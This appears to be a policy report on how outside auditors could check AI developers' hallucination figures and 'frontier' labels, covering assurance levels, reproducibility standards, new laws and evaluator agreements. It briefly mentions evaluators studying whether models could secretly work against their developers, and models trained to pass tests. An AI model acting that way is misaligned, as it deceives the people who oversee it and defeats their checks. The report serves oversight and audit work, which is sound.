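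A company also can't simply publish those conversations. People tell ChatGPT about illnesses, debts and legal disputes, and removing their names may not hide who they are. This applies particularly to the medical, legal and financial prompts behind the 52.5%. But privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the number of prompts or the browsing setting, since neither would identify anyone.

Artificial Analysis also keeps questions private because developers may train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Jackson and colleagues therefore released only 10% of their questions. Outsiders can't inspect the rest, but they can judge how well the public part represents it. Artificial Analysis reported that, at the launch of version 1.1, the public and private scores of 86 models had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. If many developers had trained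 on the public questions, the public scores should have been noticeably higher.

The company also published its grading instructions for the original version, so outsiders can find faults in them. The instructions require numbers to match the reference answer to the last significant figure, but one of the examples accepts 1.75 for a person's height when the reference answer is 1.73. The grader was a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 wrote the questions, so the test could favour models from the same families. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, and say they chose the grader because it agreed best with human grading.

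Choosing prompts from past failures can also exaggerate a new model's improvement, a problem that affects OpenAI's 37.3%. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, but only one of those prompts is the same for both. If the company tests them on the 10 prompts the old model failed, the old model fails all 10 and the new one fails 1. The new model appears to make 90% fewer errors, although it is no better overall. OpenAI describes a similar effect in the GPT-6 Astra card, writing that older models' low scores on a jailbreak test are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. How much this affects the 37.3% depends on which models' failures users had flagged, and OpenAI doesn't name those models.

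Outside testers can use only what a company offers them. Fan and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the developer APIs with default search settings, which may not match ChatGPT or Claude as the public uses them. They left out Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links it returned.

Labs may also withdraw the models before anyone has finished testing them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it kept GPT-5.3 Instant available to paying ChatGPT users for three months. On 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), it began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant as well. Outsiders therefore had about three months to compare the two models in ChatGPT.

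## What an outside checker would need to see

An outsider who can only use ChatGPT can't check how OpenAI arrived at its figure of a 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims, or why it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because the evidence is in the company's records. A checker would need fairly few of those records, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish all of them.

### Checking a label

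To judge whether a developer classified a model correctly, an outsider needs four things:

- the rule that the developer applied, in the version that was in force that day;
- the measurement that the rule requires, either a record of training compute and how the developer counted it, or a set of test scores;
- the models that the developer compared it with, including their versions and settings;
- the name or role of whoever decided, with the date and the reasons.

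For GPT-4.1, OpenAI disclosed a rule and a comparison model, but not the scores or who decided.

The checker also needs a list of the developer's other models, including those it did not call frontier. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for a related mistake, in which an auditor confirms that the flagship is well controlled but misses a riskier variant elsewhere in the company. An auditor who examines only the models a developer calls frontier will likewise miss any that the developer wrongly left out.

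### Checking a hallucination rate

A hallucination rate needs a different set of records:

- the prompts, or a random sample that the developer kept out of training;
- the raw answers from both models, including abstentions;
- the grader, its instructions and its error rate;
- the settings, especially web search and reasoning effort;
- the exact version of each model.

A checker who has the raw answers can recalculate the hallucination rate using any denominator, such as all the questions or only those the model answered. The choice matters when a model often declines to answer. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in OpenAI's hallucination tests.

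The grader's error rate has two parts. Let *f* be the share of true claims that the grader wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of false claims that it misses. Then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

Suppose again that the measured rates are 4% for an old model and 1.9% for a new one. If *f* is 1% and *m* is 10% for both models, the true rates are about 3.4% and 1.0%, a reduction of 70%. But if *f* is only 0.2% for the new model, meaning the grader wrongly rejects fewer of its true claims, the new model's true rate is about 1.9% and the reduction is 44%. The developer would announce a 52.5% reduction in both cases. A checker therefore needs both error rates for each model, rather than a single agreement figure.

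A developer could reasonably divide the evidence between the public and an auditor like this:

| Evidence | What it could publish | What it could show only to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and comparison models | The rule, and the names and versions of released models | Results for unreleased models |
| Training compute | Whether the total is above the threshold | Training logs and the exact count |
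| Test scores behind a label | Scores on public benchmarks | Tests involving weapons or cyberattacks |
| Decision | Who decided, when and why, in brief | Minutes and internal messages |
| Prompts and answers | Examples that reveal nothing about users | Users' conversations, in a secure environment |
| Grader | Its name, instructions and error rates | Its judgements on private conversations |
| Settings and model version | All of it | Nothing |

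Training compute is the clearest case for private inspection. A developer may not want rivals to know the exact total, because they could use it to estimate the model's size and cost. The public only needs to know whether the model is above the threshold, so an auditor could read the logs in private and publish only that answer.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of this kind for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below. The costs are the team's own estimates and are very uncertain.

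| Level | Time and cost | Access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API (a connection for programs), its written reasoning, the ability to switch off safety filters, and written statements about training |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, compute records, records of decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments |
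| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, full training data, detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof, and authority to examine any decision |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, and several independent audit teams |

At AAL-1, an auditor can put its own questions to a known version of a model and measure its hallucination rate independently. The auditor can't confirm the rate the company reported, and has to take the company's account of training largely on trust.

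AAL-2 is the first level that would meet most of the needs listed above. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal tests to check whether the company ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues say this can reveal "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results". The auditor also reads release checklists and decision records, and develops statistical signatures to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. At this level, the auditor still assumes that the company isn't deceiving it and that the samples are representative.

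Compute records also start at AAL-2, but proper compute accounting is technically difficult. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute use on trust. An auditor could confirm that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size only at AAL-3. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

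Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, so a developer couldn't keep a model out of a thorough audit just by calling it non-frontier. This is probably the proposal's main advantage for checking labels. An AAL-1 audit wouldn't have this advantage because it covers only one system.

The proposal only marginally covers ordinary hallucination rates. Brundage and colleagues list false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent. But when they compared their risk categories with 300 recorded AI incidents, they set aside a case of invented citations in a machine-learning book because it had not caused very significant harm.

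### A standard for published safety claims

In May 2026, four Oxford computer scientists proposed a rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, and they list the materials needed to check each of five types of claim.

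| Type of claim | Materials needed | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses most harmful prompts | Prompts, judging procedure, scoring rubric, model version | Prompts withheld, no instructions for raters |
| Alignment training reduced harmful output | Training settings, the model that scored answers in training, the test pipeline, the original model | Scoring model and pipeline almost never released |
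| Outside testers found no dangerous help above a threshold | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test | Protocol and reason almost never published |
| The model resists nearly all jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rubric, model version | Jailbreaks withheld, no rubric |
| The model poses a low risk | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Vague method, internal testers only |

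Authors would list every such claim and assign each to one of three disclosure tiers. In the public tier, they release enough for others to rerun the test. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the materials, and the public gets a summary of the methods and results with reasons for any redactions. In the restricted tier, not even a confidential panel can see the evidence, so authors may mention the claim as context but can't use it to show that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

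Labs would also have to state the model version they tested, the test environment, and the uncertainty in the results. Reviewers would flag numerical safety claims without confidence intervals. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic used a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that others could reproduce it. A fixed index would also suit hallucination tests with web search, because the live web changes between runs.

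The materials in the first row are almost the same as those needed to check a hallucination rate, but the standard would rarely apply to one. It covers claims that a model is safe enough or adequately protected, and leaves out purely descriptive numbers, such as "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", unless they are used to support such a conclusion.

The standard would cover a "frontier" label more easily. It applies to models above either of the legal compute thresholds, and to smaller ones if the claim helps to justify a broad release. A paper that called a model "not frontier" to explain why the model needed no safety report would probably qualify. But a conference can only set rules for papers submitted to it, and OpenAI explained its decision on GPT-4.1 to reporters and on X, so those rules would not have applied. Even for conference papers, the first trial of the confidential panel would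 handle at most five a year.

### A label based on one index

Neither proposal settles how to combine different benchmarks into a single ranking. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In the paper's main method, a model is frontier if it scores higher than every model the same company has released before. In an alternative, industry-wide version, the model must score higher than every earlier model from any company.

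The label determines which models are included in a test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. The test divides a company's recent rate of improvement by its historical rate. A ratio of 5 or more, over at least three months, would cross the threshold. The 5 comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which refers to achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to doubling the rate of progress over a year. If "several months" means three, the two standards imply the same extra progress, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed each add 12 months' worth.

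The historical rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 16 points and 357 days apart, or about 16.4 points a year. The result for Mythos, which scored 161, depends on which earlier model is the starting point.

| Starting point | Its score | Gain | Days between releases | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
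| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's previous frontier model, but it came out less than three months before Mythos, so the rule requires a comparison with Opus 4.5, which gives a ratio of 2.66. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the ratio against Opus 4.6 to show that Mythos would not cross the threshold either way. To reach a ratio of 5 against Opus 4.5, Mythos would have had to gain about 30 points, almost twice its actual gain.

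They read the scores off a PDF of Anthropic's system card, so the figures are imprecise. If each of the four scores behind the 3.29 were off by one point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be about 4.6, still below 5 but not by much. The historical rate is also based on only two models, although the method calls for a trend line fitted to a company's scores over a fixed period.

Anthropic calculated its index from its own selection of benchmarks, which is a bigger problem for a checker. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the public ECI, and an outsider can't use Epoch AI's figures to confirm the 161 or to rank Mythos against a rival's model. The ratio is still meaningful if Anthropic measured all its models the same way, but a checker would need the benchmark results, the weights and the test settings to confirm that.

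The definition removes much of the discretion from the label. Once everyone uses the same index, a company can't call its highest-scoring model non-frontier by emphasising mathematics over general knowledge. But it could still affect the result by choosing the benchmarks itself, or by holding back a release so that the same gain appears to have taken longer. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may therefore need to see a model's capabilities before release.

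The paper also proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk that an outsider could apply. A model would meet it by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts. Such a threshold would make it easier to dispute a developer's view that a model has no "plausible chance" of being dangerous. Anterola and colleagues found no comparable test for biological risk and proposed no working threshold for it.

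### What laws and pledges cover

Illinois has the strongest legal requirement. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but only from 1 January 2028 must large developers have an independent auditor check every year whether they have complied with it.

Audits under Illinois's frontier AI act should check the "frontier" label indirectly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act's definitions and thresholds closely track those of California's SB 53, which uses training compute. The act requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and to tell whether any reports are missing, an auditor has to know which models are above the threshold. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on auditors'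 access and on publishing the results, so the public may also learn some of what auditors find. The act is about catastrophic risk, so an auditor would probably have no reason to check hallucination figures unless a developer had made them part of its own safety framework.

California's governor signed two bills on AI audits in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The registry could help a company or regulator find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't appear to require any developer to hire one. The two bills would therefore lead to a check of a "frontier" label only if another law or a contract called for the audit. They are even less likely to lead to a check of a hallucination rate, because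 compliance with SB 53 doesn't depend on one.

In a voluntary White House accord in late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR reports no promise to have anyone check frontier labels or hallucination rates. An auditor could include either in a review of safety practices, but only if the company agreed.

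Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator with that access could check a "frontier" label or a hallucination figure, but Anthropic hasn't promised that its evaluators will check either.

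OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access would provide much of what a checker needs to check a hallucination rate and part of what it needs to check a "frontier" label. But the four organisations will use it for other questions, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's review of what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss is the closest to either subject.

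In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. He hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

### Objections to outside checks

Developers' main objection is that evaluators could learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval of whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether there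 were major redactions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use monitored computers, or divide the work so that no one sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Reuters says one measure under discussion is to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. This conflicts with the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who want to stop companies from observing the tests so that they can't train models to pass them.

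Trade secrets are a fairly weak reason to refuse a check of labels or hallucination rates, because an auditor can publish a useful conclusion without the underlying data. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how redactions might work. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI removed a compute figure on these terms, the auditor could still report that the model was above the threshold.

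Test questions can also leak, and a model trained on them will look more accurate than it is. A private audit reduces this risk, and some checks don't require the developer's questions. The auditor could write new questions to the same specification, or sample user conversations from after the model's training ended. The result wouldn't match the published rate exactly, but a large difference would call for an explanation.

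An auditor could confirm the 52.5% without showing that users will see anything like it in everyday use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. It would still be useful to know that the calculation was right and that the company had not chosen the most flattering of several results.

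The hardest objection to answer is that some auditors depend on the companies they audit. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

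Outside funding solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator that wants access to the next model still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying evaluators through insurers, a fund run by regulators, or an industry levy. They also recommend waiting periods for staff who move between labs and auditors. They don't endorse any one of the funding options, because there is little evidence on which works best.

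Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Under OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo, evaluators may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Access to employees matters particularly for checking labels, because an employee may be the only source on who decided that a model was not frontier, and why.
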